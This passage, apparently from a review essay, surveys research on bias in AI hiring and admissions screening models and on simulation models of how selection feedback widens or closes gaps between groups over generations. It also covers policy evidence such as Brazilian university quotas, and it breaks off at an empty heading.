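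The direction of bias can depend on the task as much as on the model. In the admissions experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, most models favoured applicants whose parents had not been to college. But in *FairCoder* (2025), models wrote code to score university applicants, and all of them gave higher scores to applicants whose parents held advanced degrees. An employer might therefore get a different bias by asking a model to write a screening program than by asking the same model to judge each CV.

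### Clues that survive when names are removed

Many employers delete names and other identifying details before screening. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much this hides, using invented CVs for jobs in Singapore. They started with 100 plain CVs and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly from these details alone. They inferred ethnicity mostly from languages, and gender from clubs and hobbies.

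The researchers then had 18 models judge the CVs in pairs and by score. Averaged across models, the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6 to 7 percentage points. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian and Malay women last. Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably narrow the gaps, which were slightly larger on average with explanations.

The experiment did not vary parental background, so its numbers can't be applied to it. But deleting names from CVs leaves tennis and sailing on the page, just as it leaves temple volunteering. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines whether comparing a CV with a version that lacks the whole extra section can itself create apparent preferences. If so, this would distort how often the longer CVs beat the plain ones, but it would distort the gaps between ethnic groups less, because every group's CVs had the extra section.

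Results often differ on which group hiring models favour. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which models favoured white applicants and others in which they favoured Black applicants and women. In its own experiment, five models estimated salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in versions that differed only in signs of gender and ethnicity. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average, but the racial gaps were less consistent. An employer therefore learns little about its own system from an audit of a different one.

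### Models that prefer their own writing

Applicants now use language models to write CVs, and employers use them to read CVs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when both use the same model. They took 2,245 CVs that people wrote before such tools were common, and had each model write a new opening summary for every CV from the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

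After the researchers controlled for features of the writing, the larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. This figure is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the other one, so GPT-4o, at 82%, would choose its own 91 times in 100. The smallest models showed little or no such bias. When both summaries were AI-written, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's.

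Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with ten CVs competing for four interviews. Candidates who used the employer's model to write their summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with a human-written summary. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text cut its bias from 82% to 61%, and having it vote alongside two small models cut the bias to 30%.

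This affects mobility only if use of the tools depends on parental background, which the experiment did not measure. Suppose that using the right model raises a person's chance of an interview from 10% to 14%, and that 70% of applicants from richer families use it but only 50% of those from poorer ones. The richer group's chance would be 12.8%, about 7% higher than the poorer group's 12.0%. That gap is small, and it would disappear if everybody used the same free tool. Help with writing could also narrow an existing gap. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which such help improved applicants' writing and raised their chances of getting hired. Applicants whose parents could not have edited a CV for them may gain the most.

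### What the law makes auditors test

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit. The audit reports selection ratios like those above by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by parental background. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the law for giving employers discretion over whether it covers them, which many have used to avoid publishing anything. They also criticise the official guidance because it appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and employers, the kind of pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. A 2025 executive order has made it uncertain how far federal agencies will enforce rules against adverse impact.

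The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires their developers to check the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include social origin, property and birth. A developer could reasonably read the requirement as covering parental background, but the Act does not name it as something to measure. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the original date may have changed.

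Some laws protect applicants directly. Australia's Fair Work Act forbids employers to discriminate based on social origin, Quebec's human rights charter covers "social condition", and France's Labour Code covers vulnerability caused by a person's economic situation. These laws let a rejected applicant complain, but they don't require employers to test their models. An applicant who never learns how the model scored other people has little evidence to support a complaint.

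No published audit of a hiring model appears to have linked applicants to their parents' income. This is possible in principle, since pymetrics gave each applicant a permanent identifier and Canadian tax records already connect parents, children and employers. However, joining these records would raise serious privacy questions. Asking applicants about their parents' education or occupation, as a growning number of British employers do, would be much easier. If a model recommended 58% of applicants from graduate families, an auditor would need about 290 applicants from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that it recommended applicants from non-graduate families at 0.8 times that rate. An average position at pymetrics received about four times as many applications as those two groups combined.

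## Whether the effects fade or grow over generations: the simulation studies

If the slope is fixed below 1, like the 0.4 in the opening section's example, differences between families fade over the generations. The question is whether feedback from selection can push the slope above 1, at least over part of the range, so that a lead in one generation becomes a bigger lead in the next.

Researchers who simulate this usually follow groups and not families. They write down a rule that turns a group's position in one generation, x, into its position in the next, f(x), and look for resting points, where f(x) = x. If f(x) rises by less than one point for every extra point of x, two groups get closer each generation and end up in the same place. If it rises by more than one point over some range, there can be two stable resting points, and a group's start determines which one it reaches. (Retraining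 worked in a similar way, with errors fading when the feedback coefficient was below 1.)

### A university that values wealth

Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations*, built a model in which either outcome is possible. Two groups have the same distribution of talent but different average wealth. A university sees a test score that mixes an applicant's talent and wealth, and it knows each group's average wealth. It wants students with some mixture of the two, because richer students pay full fees and may donate later. The share of a group that gets in becomes the average wealth of that group's next generation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

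next average wealth = Φ(K · (w · current average wealth − τ)).

w is the weight the university puts on wealth, τ is its cut-off, and K is larger when the test is a less accurate measure of what the university wants. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. The rule's slope is at most about 0.4 · K · w. If K · w is below about 2.5, the slope is always below 1, so two groups must converge.

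If the university cares only about talent, w is 0 and the gap disappears in one generation. The university closes the gap by requiring higher test scores from the richer group, whose scores depend more on money. A screening model that ignored background could not make that adjustment.

In one of the paper's examples, the university gives wealth 90% of the weight, while the test measures almost only talent. By the formula, a group that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.39, 0.21 and 0.04 over three generations and ends near zero. A group that starts at 0.7 rises to 0.76, 0.85 and 0.93 and ends at 0.98. The dividing line between falling and rising is at about 0.61.

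A test that measured wealth better would close this gap. When the test reveals little about an applicant's own wealth, a university that wants rich students relies on the average wealth of the applicant's group, so group membership largely decides who gets in. If the test used the university's own mixture, the steepest slope would fall from about 2 to 0.36, so at least 64% of any gap would disappear each generation. Acharya and colleagues would prefer that the university value talent more, but they note that redesigning a test to measure talent can backfire if the university's aims stay the same.

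The simulations covered a grid of parameter values, leaving out those already known to rule out two stable resting points, and found two such points in roughly 30% of the remaining cases. None of the values came from data, so that figure is not an estimate for real universities. The model also has no fixed number of places, so admitting more of one group doesn't leave fewer places for the other. In the model, gaps last only if the selector rewards wealth itself, as colleges do when they favour the children of graduates, and this result seems likely to carry over to real universities.

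### Two identical groups and scarce places

Most models of this kind begin with groups that already differ, often in talent, opportunity or evaluation. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, by Pokharel, Sen, Das and Ziani, cites Baek and Makhdoumi's 2023 work on the feedback loop of statistical discrimination as an example, but its own model starts with two identical groups and a college that selects perfectly by merit.

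Each person is a high type, with good earning prospects, or a low type. The college has places for a share c of the population, which is less than half. Suppose each group has 1,000 members and c is 0.3, so there are 600 places. The allocation rule has two cases:

- If there are more high types than places, only high types get in, and each group receives places in proportion to its number of high types. With 700 high types in group A and 100 in group B, A gets 525 places and B gets 75.
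- If there are more places than high types, every high type gets in, and the remaining places go to low types in proportion to their numbers. With 400 high types in A and 100 in B, 100 places remain for 600 low types in A and 900 in B. A gets 40 of them and B gets 60.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only non-random rule that puts high types first, gives people of the same type equal chances in both groups, and fills every place. A flawless screening model would apply this rule.

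Anyone who then attends college becomes or remains a high type with probability p. A high type who does not get in remains one with a much lower probability, q, and a low type who does not get in stays low. Children start with the type their parents ended up with, and the college selects again.

With equal treatment, there is only one resting point, where the share of high types in each group is c · p, or 27% if p is 0.9. The groups reach it on average from any starting point, but this can take many generations. Once there are places left for low types, each generation's gap is p · (1 − R) times the previous generation's, where R is a low type's chance of getting in. If college nearly guarantees success, the trailing group catches up almost entirely through the few places left for low types. The table applies the model's rules to a gap of 30 percentage points, with 40% high types in A and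 10% in B.

| Generations later | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.9, with a small advantage for the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 25 points | 27 points |
| 5 | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 7 | 18 |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | 15 |

In the paper's simulations, which started from an 80-point gap, raising p from 0.70 to 0.96 made the average time to reach near-equality almost seven times longer. Changing the probability q had little effect. Ten generations is at least 250 years, so nobody alive today would see a gap close at this speed.

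Chance also opens new gaps between the groups, because some people succeed after college and others fail. With 100 people in each group and places for a tenth of the population, the largest gap in 100 generations averaged about 10 points, while only about 10% of people were high types on average. In larger populations, these chance differences average out. The researchers say chance matters little for university admissions, but more for promotions or for fellowships with a handful of winners.

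### When the leading group gets an advantage

The third column of figures in the table adds what the paper calls an affinity advantage. In whichever group has more high types, members who miss out on college have an extra chance ε of becoming or staying high types, perhaps because relatives and neighbours help them find good jobs. In the table ε is 3 percentage points. The groups settle at 35% and 20% high types, and the leading group gets 62% of the college places. Two groups that began exactly equal would end up at the same percentages once chance had put one of them ahead.

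A larger bonus can shut the trailing group out altogether. That happens when ε reaches

2c(1 − p) / (1 − 2c).

With p at 0.9, the threshold is 2.5 percentage points if the college has places for 10% of the population, 15 points if it has places for 30%, and 40 points if it has places for 40%. A small advantage therefore does much more damage when places are scarce. At the threshold with places for 30%, 60% of the leading group are high types and none of the other group are.

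Two assumptions make this result harsher. Low types who miss out on college can never rise unless they belong to the leading group, so the trailing group can recover only through college. The bonus is also the same whether a group leads by one person or by 50 points. If the bonus grew in proportion to the lead, a small gap in the example would still close, only more slowly, unless each 10 points of lead added about 2 points or more to the chances of the people the college rejected.

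The paper also reports a more complex simulation with continuous ability and two groups of 500 members, run for 500 generations. The college admits the most able applicants and raises their ability. A child inherits the parent's ability and some or all of that boost, with some random variation. Without an affinity advantage, the groups shared the places about equally. When rejected members of the leading group received an average boost of 0.06, compared with 1 for attending college, their group took about 60% of places. With boosts of 0.24 or more, it often took over 70%. Adding college places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

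The simulation supports the claim that small advantages accumulate, but only weakly supports the claim that gaps would close without the bonus. Nothing in it pulls a family's ability back towards the average. A group that began ahead would win more places and so more boosts, and its lead in average ability would grow even without the bonus. The experiments start with identical groups, so they do not test what happens to an initial lead.

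### Groups can converge while families stay put

The gap between two groups is a different measure from the link between parents' and children's incomes. Pokharel and colleagues report results for groups, but the rules of their model also determine what happens to families. At the resting point with equal treatment, a high-type parent's child gets into college and has a 90% chance of being a high type. A low-type parent's child has a 4.1% chance of getting in and a 3.7% chance of being a high type. The 86-point difference in the chance of being a high type equals the correlation between parents' and children's types. That correlation is much higher than any figure in the opening section's table of countries, even though the two groups are exactly equal.

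Adding the 3-point advantage creates a permanent 15-point gap between the groups, but the correlation between parents' and children's types remains 0.86, so measuring only that correlation would miss the effect. Low-type families in the leading group rise a little more often than before, and those in the trailing group a little less often.

The groups in these models are also permanent, like ethnic groups or, roughly, regions. But if someone with poor parents becomes rich, their own children will have a rich parent. The models therefore apply to parental background most directly where poverty follows a lasting group, for example because families stay in the same area.

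A gap between groups can also close without any rise in mobility. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, illustrate convergence with American degrees. In 1967, 13% of men aged 25 or over and 8% of women had a bachelor's degree. By 2015, 32% of men and 33% of women had one. Brothers and sisters have the same parents, so this gap could close even if children's education depended on their parents' as much as before.

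### When a place helps or harms the person who gets it

Pokharel and colleagues assume that college never harms anyone. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, allow for harm, using loans as their main example. A bank lends to people whose credit scores are above a cut-off. Repaying raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, while the scores of people the bank rejects stay the same on average. The model follows the same people through a single round of decisions, so nothing passes between generations.

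Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. Under those assumptions, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan profits on average only if that chance is above 80%. Applicants whose chance is between two thirds and 80% would be expected to gain from a loan that the bank would expect to lose money on.

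A rule that made the bank lend to Black and white applicants at the same rate could help the people in that band. But at this ratio of losses to profits, the rule pushed lending so far down the scale that the average score of Black applicants fell. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a repaid loan, the bank lent so cautiously that the equal-rate rule did not lower their average score. A different rule, which gave people who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups, did not lower the average in either case.

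The parallel in admissions is a student who leaves with debts but no degree. Liu and colleagues mention colleges as an application but have no data on how much failing in college harms a student. They also show that if an institution underestimates the disadvantaged group, as a model trained on selective labels might, equal selection rates help under a wider range of conditions.

The distribution of scores and the repayment rates came from real records, but the changes of 75 and 150 points did not. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) gives a method for learning such effects from records of what happened after an earlier model's decisions. To apply it to mobility, a university would need records of its former students' children, and few screening models have been in use long enough to have affected those children.

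In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) extended the lending model to people who apply more than once, and found that a slightly fairer rule can end up costing the institution less. A bank roughly breaks even on applicants at its cut-off. If it accepts one who repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If the person defaults, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. The cut-off that is most profitable today is therefore slightly too strict in the long run, provided that repayment raises scores and the fairer rule helps the disadvantaged group without rejecting more people from the other group.

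An employer could benefit in this way from staff who later compete for promotion. A university would gain little, because its graduates rarely apply again and their children may apply elsewhere. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that an institution that judges itself by accuracy may appear to gain because rejected or failing applicants have become less qualified and so easier to classify. The biased coin in the section on entrenchment had the same problem.

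### Selecting two groups at the same rate

Mouzannar and colleagues examined equal selection rates over many rounds. They describe each group by the share of its members who are qualified. An institution that knows who is qualified selects those people, and the next cohort responds to what it saw happen to its own group:

next share qualified = π · f₁ + (1 − π) · f₀.

Here π is the current share, f₁ is the chance that a potentially qualified person in the next cohort turns out qualified, and f₀ is the same chance for everyone else. Both chances depend on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution selected from the group. Without further rules, the groups may converge or settle at different levels, depending on f₁ and f₀.

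Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and the institution must select both groups at the same rate. It can cut A's rate to 30%, which turns away two in five of A's qualified members, or raise B's rate to 50%, which takes all of B's qualified members and two in seven of its unqualified members. A profit-maximising institution compares the value of the extra qualified recruits from A with the cost of the unqualified recruits from B. If A makes up 60% of the population, the institution will raise B's rate as long as an unqualified recruit costs less than 1.5 times what a qualified one earns it.

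Cutting A's rate always makes the groups equal in the long run, except from a few exact starting points, as long as staying qualified is at least as easy as becoming qualified. But it can do so by making both groups less qualified than they would have been without the rule. Raising B's rate doesn't guarantee equality, and it can even create a lasting gap between groups that would have converged without any rule. If it produces equality, the population ends up as qualified as it would have been without the rule, or more so.

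Mouzannar and colleagues use this to explain why people disagree about "mismatch", the theory that admitting less prepared students harms them. Both sides can be right, depending on whether the extra places lead to equality. The model can't be used to predict which case applies to a real university, because f₁ and f₀ are abstract functions that nobody has fitted to data. The institution in the model also has no fixed number of places. An institution with a fixed number would usually have to cut A's rate when it raised B's.

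### Temporary rules

If a group is stuck at the lower of two resting points, a temporary intervention may be enough to move it to the higher one. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models a labour market in two stages. Firms hire first for temporary jobs, where a rule requires them to take equal shares of each group, and later for permanent jobs, where they choose the best performers. Each group's reputation carries over from one round to the next. Groups with fewer resources invest less in skills, which keeps their reputation low, so firms expect less of them. In the model, workers who do well in the temporary jobs raise the reputation of their whole group, and in time the rule is no longer needed.

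Hu and Chen argue that treating similar individuals alike may not be enough to start this process. In a companion paper, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017), they show that the unequal outcome may persist without a targeted intervention, and that it is inefficient, because some people could be better off without anyone being worse off. On this account, a screening model that gave equally skilled applicants equal scores would not change the gap.

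Acharya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about money. In their example, a subsidy can stop once it lifts the poorer group's average wealth past 0.61, because that wealth then keeps rising without it. They found that one large payment is often cheaper in the long run than several small ones, but small payments are better if the funder cares little about the future.

A temporary rule achieves less in the other models. If there is a single resting point, the groups would converge anyway and the rule only speeds this up, though that is still worthwhile if convergence would otherwise take ten generations. In the model with an affinity advantage, bringing two groups level would not last, because whichever group next gained a lead by chance would get the bonus, and the gap would reopen. To have a lasting effect, a rule would have to remove the bonus or add places.

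### What decides whether a gap lasts

| Model | What feeds back | What carries over | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | Admission raises a group's wealth | Group's average wealth | One shared level or two separate ones | How much the university values wealth, and how well the test fits its aims |
| *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, equal treatment | College makes people high types | Parent's type | Gaps close, sometimes very slowly | How much college matters |
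| *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, affinity advantage | The leading group's rejected members get a bonus | Parent's type | Permanent gap | Size of the bonus and number of places |
| Liu and colleagues | Loans raise or lower scores | A person's own score, for one round | Equal lending rates help or harm | Cost of failure compared with the gain from success |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | As above, and people reapply | A person's own score | A fairer rule can cost the institution less | Whether a place improves borderline applicants' prospects |
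| Mouzannar and colleagues | Selection rates affect who becomes qualified | Share of the group that is qualified | Equality at a higher or lower level, or a lasting gap | Which group's selection rate changes |
| Hu and Chen | Workers' performance changes their group's reputation | Group reputation | A temporary rule ends the gap | Whether the rule covers entry-level jobs |

Only the two lending studies use real data, and both take their score distributions and repayment rates from the same American credit records. The models in the first three rows of the table use assumed numbers, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is.

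The measured slopes from the opening section give some idea of which case is realistic. Suppose a child's expected income rank rises by 0.3 for each extra rank of the parents and by a further 0.4 for each extra rank in the average of the parents' group, through its schools, contacts or reputation with employers. The gap between two groups then shrinks to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of its size each generation. A gap of 20 ranks becomes 14, then 10, then 7. Without the group effect, it would become 6 and then 2. The gap would grow only if the group effect were above 0.7, more than twice the effect of a child's own parents.

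A screening model strengthens the group effect if it scores people by their school, their neighbourhood or their resemblance to existing staff, and this could plausibly slow the closing of a gap by a generation or two. A gap between large groups would grow without limit only if the effect were much stronger, and the feedback in Comerford and colleagues' income model also levelled off after a few generations. Permanent gaps are more plausible for a small number of very valuable places, such as those at Ivy-Plus colleges or top law firms, where contacts help a lot and a slight advantage makes a large difference.

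## Choosing students or workers to maximise results over several generations

Most institutions in those simulations choose whoever serves them best in the current round, without considering the effect on the next generation. Heidari and Kleinberg worked out how a society would choose if it did consider that effect. Their society wants as many people as possible to succeed, now and in later generations. Although equality is not one of its goals, it still often prefers a disadvantaged applicant to an advantaged one with a slightly better chance of success.

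Suppose a university has one place left. A disadvantaged applicant has a 0.50 chance of finishing the degree and an advantaged one has a 0.52 chance, so choosing the disadvantaged applicant lowers the expected number of graduates by 0.02. But if that applicant graduates, their child will grow up in better circumstances. Suppose this raises the child's chance of finishing a degree by 0.3, the child has a one-in-two chance of being offered a place, and a graduate in the next generation counts for 0.9 of a graduate today. The expected gain is 0.50 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.07, more than three times the loss. Choosing the advantaged applicant brings no such gain, because their child will grow up in better circumstances either way.

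This calculation covers only the next generation, and the result depends heavily on the child's chance of a place. If that chance is one in ten, the gain falls to about 0.014, which is less than the loss. Counting later generations could make the gain larger than the loss again. If each generation passed on 40% of the advantage, the total gain would be about 0.021.

### Two groups and two cut-offs

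In the full model, as in the opening section, a disadvantaged person of ability a succeeds with probability σa and an advantaged one with probability σa + τ. Ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. Each generation has opportunities for a share c of the population. A disadvantaged person who succeeds joins the advantaged group, and their child starts there. Advantaged people stay advantaged even if they fail. Everyone has one child, whose ability is drawn at random, independently of the parent's.

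A planner knows each applicant's chance of success exactly and sets a cut-off for each group, θ_D for the disadvantaged and θ_A for the advantaged. The aim is to maximise

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the share of people who get an opportunity and succeed in the present generation, r₁ is the same share in the next, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later successes.

Because the number of places is fixed, lowering one cut-off raises the other, so the planner has only one number to choose in each generation. The difficulty is that the best choice today depends on what the next generation's mix of families will be worth, which depends on the best choice then. Dynamic programming deals with this by defining V(φ), the highest total the society can reach when a share φ of its people is disadvantaged. It satisfies

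V(φ) = the largest possible value of [successes now + δ · V(φ′)],

where φ′ is the disadvantaged share that today's choice produces in the next generation.

At the best pair of cut-offs, moving one more place between the groups gains nothing. Giving a place to the weakest successful applicant from the disadvantaged group, instead of the weakest from the advantaged group, loses θ_A − θ_D successes now. With probability θ_D, it also creates one more advantaged family, whose value to later generations we can call v. So

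θ_A − θ_D = δ · θ_D · v.

A planner who ignores the future (δ = 0) applies the same cut-off to everybody, as a university does when it ranks applicants by predicted success. The scores in this model are perfectly accurate, so the preference for disadvantaged applicants comes entirely from the goal of maximising results over several generations.

### When the preference is permanent, temporary or absent

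Heidari and Kleinberg proved that the answer depends on whether the disadvantaged share of the population is above a tipping point,

φ* = 1 − (cσ / 2τ) · (1 + √(1 + 2τδ / (1 − δ))).

If the formula gives a negative number, φ* is 0, and if it gives more than 1 − c, φ* is 1 − c. Above the tipping point, disadvantaged applicants face a lower cut-off. At or below it, they get no places, because even the most able of them is less likely to succeed than the weakest advantaged applicant who gets a place, and the future gain is too small to make up the difference.

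The table uses σ = 0.8 and τ = 0.2, as in the opening section, and shows how small the disadvantaged group has to be before the planner stops giving it places. If a generation lasts 25 years, a δ of 0.9 means discounting the future by about 0.4% a year, and a δ of 0.5 by about 2.8%.

| Places, as a share of the population | No concern for the future | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
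| 5% | 80% | 78% | 69% |
| 10% | 60% | 56% | 37% |
| 20% | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a society where half the families are disadvantaged and δ is 0.9, a planner with places for 20% of the population favours disadvantaged applicants in every generation, and their group shrinks towards zero. With places for 10%, the planner favours them only until their group has shrunk to 37%. With places for 5%, the planner never favours them.

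Temporary help permanently leaves 37% of the population without access to the opportunity. The planner stops there because there are already enough advantaged people to fill the places well, so adding one more would gain little. Maximising success over all generations is therefore a different goal from maximising mobility, although the two often favour the same choices. The table also suggests that this planner would help least where places are scarcest, such as at the Ivy-Plus colleges.

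Even permanent help for disadvantaged applicants is fairly modest. If there are places for 30% of the population and only a few disadvantaged families remain, the equations give cut-offs of about 65% for disadvantaged applicants and 76% for advantaged ones. A disadvantaged applicant then needs an ability of 0.81 to get in, rather than the 0.95 needed under a single cut-off of 76%. An advantaged applicant needs 0.70. Heidari and Kleinberg point out that their planner never chooses a less able disadvantaged person over a more able advantaged one.

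Families can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the opportunity. If this happens at the same rate in both groups, the results do not change, because each family that falls is balanced by another that rises. If advantaged families lose their position more easily than disadvantaged families gain one, the population drifts into disadvantage unless the planner keeps intervening. Heidari and Kleinberg solved this version by computer. In their example, a society that starts almost entirely disadvantaged can provide only limited help, and 60% to 80% of its people remain disadvantaged. A society that starts with a larger advantaged group can provide much more help and ends with less than 30% disadvantaged.

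The future gain could be much smaller than the model predicts, because the model allows everybody to become advantaged. Part of a real head start comes from being ahead of other people, for example by living near the best school or knowing someone at a firm with few vacancies, and no admissions policy can give that to everyone.

### Merit as a reward and merit as a contribution

The lower cut-off looks unfair if a place is a prize for the strongest application. Durlauf distinguishes two meanings of merit that public arguments tend to confuse. Under retrospective merit, a position is a reward for past achievements or existing skills. Prospective merit is how much choosing someone would contribute to a stated goal. The title of world chess champion is clearly a reward, but Durlauf thinks university admission is only indirectly comparable to a competition.

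He illustrates the difference with a strong and a weak student and two colleges, one better than the other. Someone who rewards past achievement sends the strong student to the better college. Someone who looks ahead must first specify a goal. If the goal is to produce the most outstanding graduate, the strong student should still go to the better college, as Mozart should go to Juilliard. If it is to do the best for the weaker student, the weaker student should go there. If it is to maximise the two students' combined skill at graduation, the answer depends on who gains more from the better college.

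The table gives invented skill levels at graduation for two cases.

| | Strong student, better college | Strong student, other college | Weak student, better college | Weak student, other college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 100 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Substitutes | 100 | 90 | 65 | 40 |

Student skill and college quality are complements when stronger students gain more from a better college. In the first row, the strong student gains 30 points and the weak one 20, so sending the strong student to the better college gives a total of 140, against 130 if the weak student goes instead. Skill and quality are substitutes when weaker students gain more. In the second row, the strong student gains 10 points and the weak one 25, so sending the weak student to the better college gives the higher total, 155 against 140. These totals weight both students' results equally. A screening model trained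 to predict results at the better college would rank the strong student first in both cases, because it predicts how well each student would do there and ignores how much they would gain from going.

American higher education operates as if stronger students gained more from extra resources. *The Meritocratic Consensus and Stratification in Higher Education* (Bleemer and Rothstein, 2026) reports that colleges spend 29% more per student on teaching for each additional 100 points in their students' average SAT score. Bleemer and Rothstein found little evidence to justify this. In most studies they reviewed, students with lower scores gained at least as much from attending a more selective college as students with higher scores. Intensive support programmes have brought large benefits to weaker students at the City University of New York, while online courses with little support have worked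 worse for weaker students than for stronger ones.

Bleemer and Rothstein call this weak support for substitutes, which seems right. The studies of selective colleges cannot separate the effect of resources from the effect of classmates, and one study reached the opposite conclusion. Even strong evidence for substitutes would not determine who should be admitted, because a government could respond by moving money to the colleges that weaker students already attend.

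### Why choosing the best at each stage can be worse overall

Selection happens repeatedly, at school, university and work, and each stage supplies the applicants for the next. Durlauf shows that choosing the best match at every stage can produce a worse final result, even when skill and quality are complements throughout.

Suppose two pupils are about to enter high school, and only one can go to the better school. If the stronger pupil goes there, the two leave with skills of 16 and 1. If the weaker pupil goes there, they leave with 9 and 6.25. The first option gives the higher total, 17 against 15.25, so a planner who looked only at skills at the end of high school would choose it. Both pupils then go to college, and the more skilled one goes to the better college. Suppose a student's final skill is the square root of the skill they arrive with, multiplied by 1.2 at the better college.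 The final total is then 1.2 × 4 + 1 = 5.8 if the stronger pupil went to the better high school, and 1.2 × 3 + 2.5 = 6.1 if the weaker pupil did.

In this example, mixing pupils early gives better results because the college stage has diminishing returns. An extra point of skill on arrival helps a weak student more than a strong one, so a narrow spread of skills can help more than a higher total. The college should still sort its applicants by skill, whether or not they were mixed earlier.

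The same reasoning applies to employers, whose output can depend on the spread of skills among workers as well as the average. It also applies to effort, because pupils who see that later selection will almost certainly exclude them have less reason to work. Selection now affects the incomes of the next generation of parents, and so the schools and neighbourhoods where their children develop the skills that later institutions will judge. In 2008 Durlauf wrote that he knew of no simple way to say which admissions rule was efficient once it affected later generations. Heidari and Kleinberg's model provides an answer for one simplified case.

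A university that judges its screening model by how well admitted students perform can predict every student's performance correctly and still be part of an inefficient system. It cannot detect this from its own data, because the losses occur elsewhere.

### Who would pursue such a goal

No single employer has much reason to maximise results over several generations. In the example of the last university place, the institution that chooses bears the loss of 0.02, but the gain of about 0.07 goes to whichever institution later selects the child. An employer with 1% of all jobs could expect about 1% of the gain, or 0.0007. Children sometimes follow their parents into a firm, but an employer that competes for skilled workers would have to pay those children for most of their extra productivity.

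A government is better placed to gain from choosing this way, because it taxes the children of those selected wherever they work, though it would wait decades for the money. In 2012 Brazil passed a law setting quotas in its federal universities. *Income-Based Affirmative Action in College Admissions* (Brotherhood, Herskovic and Ramos, 2022) uses Brazilian data to estimate the long-run effects of reserving places by family income. Its model includes how parents respond, which Heidari and Kleinberg left out. Parents who expect fiercer competition may spend more on their children's preparation, or give up.

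They compared two sets of quotas, one that maximises total output and one that maximises a measure of household welfare.

| | Quotas that maximise output | Quotas that maximise welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output | +0.23% | +0.10% |
| Change in earnings persistence | −2.1% | −5.7% |

In both cases, poorer applicants gain places and output rises. Under the welfare-maximising quotas, the number of students from the richest fifth of families falls by a quarter, the number from the poorest fifth triples, and nearly 80% of households are better off. Persistence falls slightly, from 0.44 to about 0.415. Raising quotas for the poorest 40% starts to reduce output once that group's admissions have roughly doubled, because the extra places start going to less able applicants.

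This gives some support to Heidari and Kleinberg's conclusion, but the mechanism is different. In the Brazilian model, parents' spending raises admission scores more than it raises real skill, so richer applicants' scores overstate their skill. A better measure of skill might achieve some of the gain without a quota. However, the direct evidence that richer applicants' scores are inflated is weak. Brotherhood and colleagues compared students in the same class with the same admission score. In a later exam, those from middle-income families outscored the richest by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and the poorest scored slightly below the richest.

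*From Kindergarten to College* (Wright and Zheng, 2025) finds the opposite for the United States. In its model, families choose between two school zones, and a selective public college reserves places for low-income students. The score needed for the remaining places rises by 11%. Richer parents respond by bidding up house prices near the better schools, which shuts out some poorer families. Mobility falls by 0.7% according to the abstract, while the IGE rises by 1.6% according to the introduction. Some data also suggest that parents respond to tougher admissions, since they spent about eight more minutes a day on their children when the admission rate at their state's leading public university fell by ten percentage points. Moving pupils between schools instead raises mobility by 2.5% in the model.

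Using an American model, Hendricks and colleagues found that preferences for poorer applicants greatly increase mobility and reduce total earnings very little. The revised version, *Selective College Access and Intergenerational Mobility* (2024), reports only a slight decline in total earnings even for larger reforms. These findings and the Brazilian results suggest that favouring poorer applicants changes total output very little in either direction. The effect on mobility is less certain, because it depends on whether richer families can recover their lead at an earlier stage.

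Even a government that could capture the gains may not want the policy. Bleemer and Rothstein see little sign that policymakers would prefer to give more teaching money to colleges with weaker students.

### Should a place reward past achievement?

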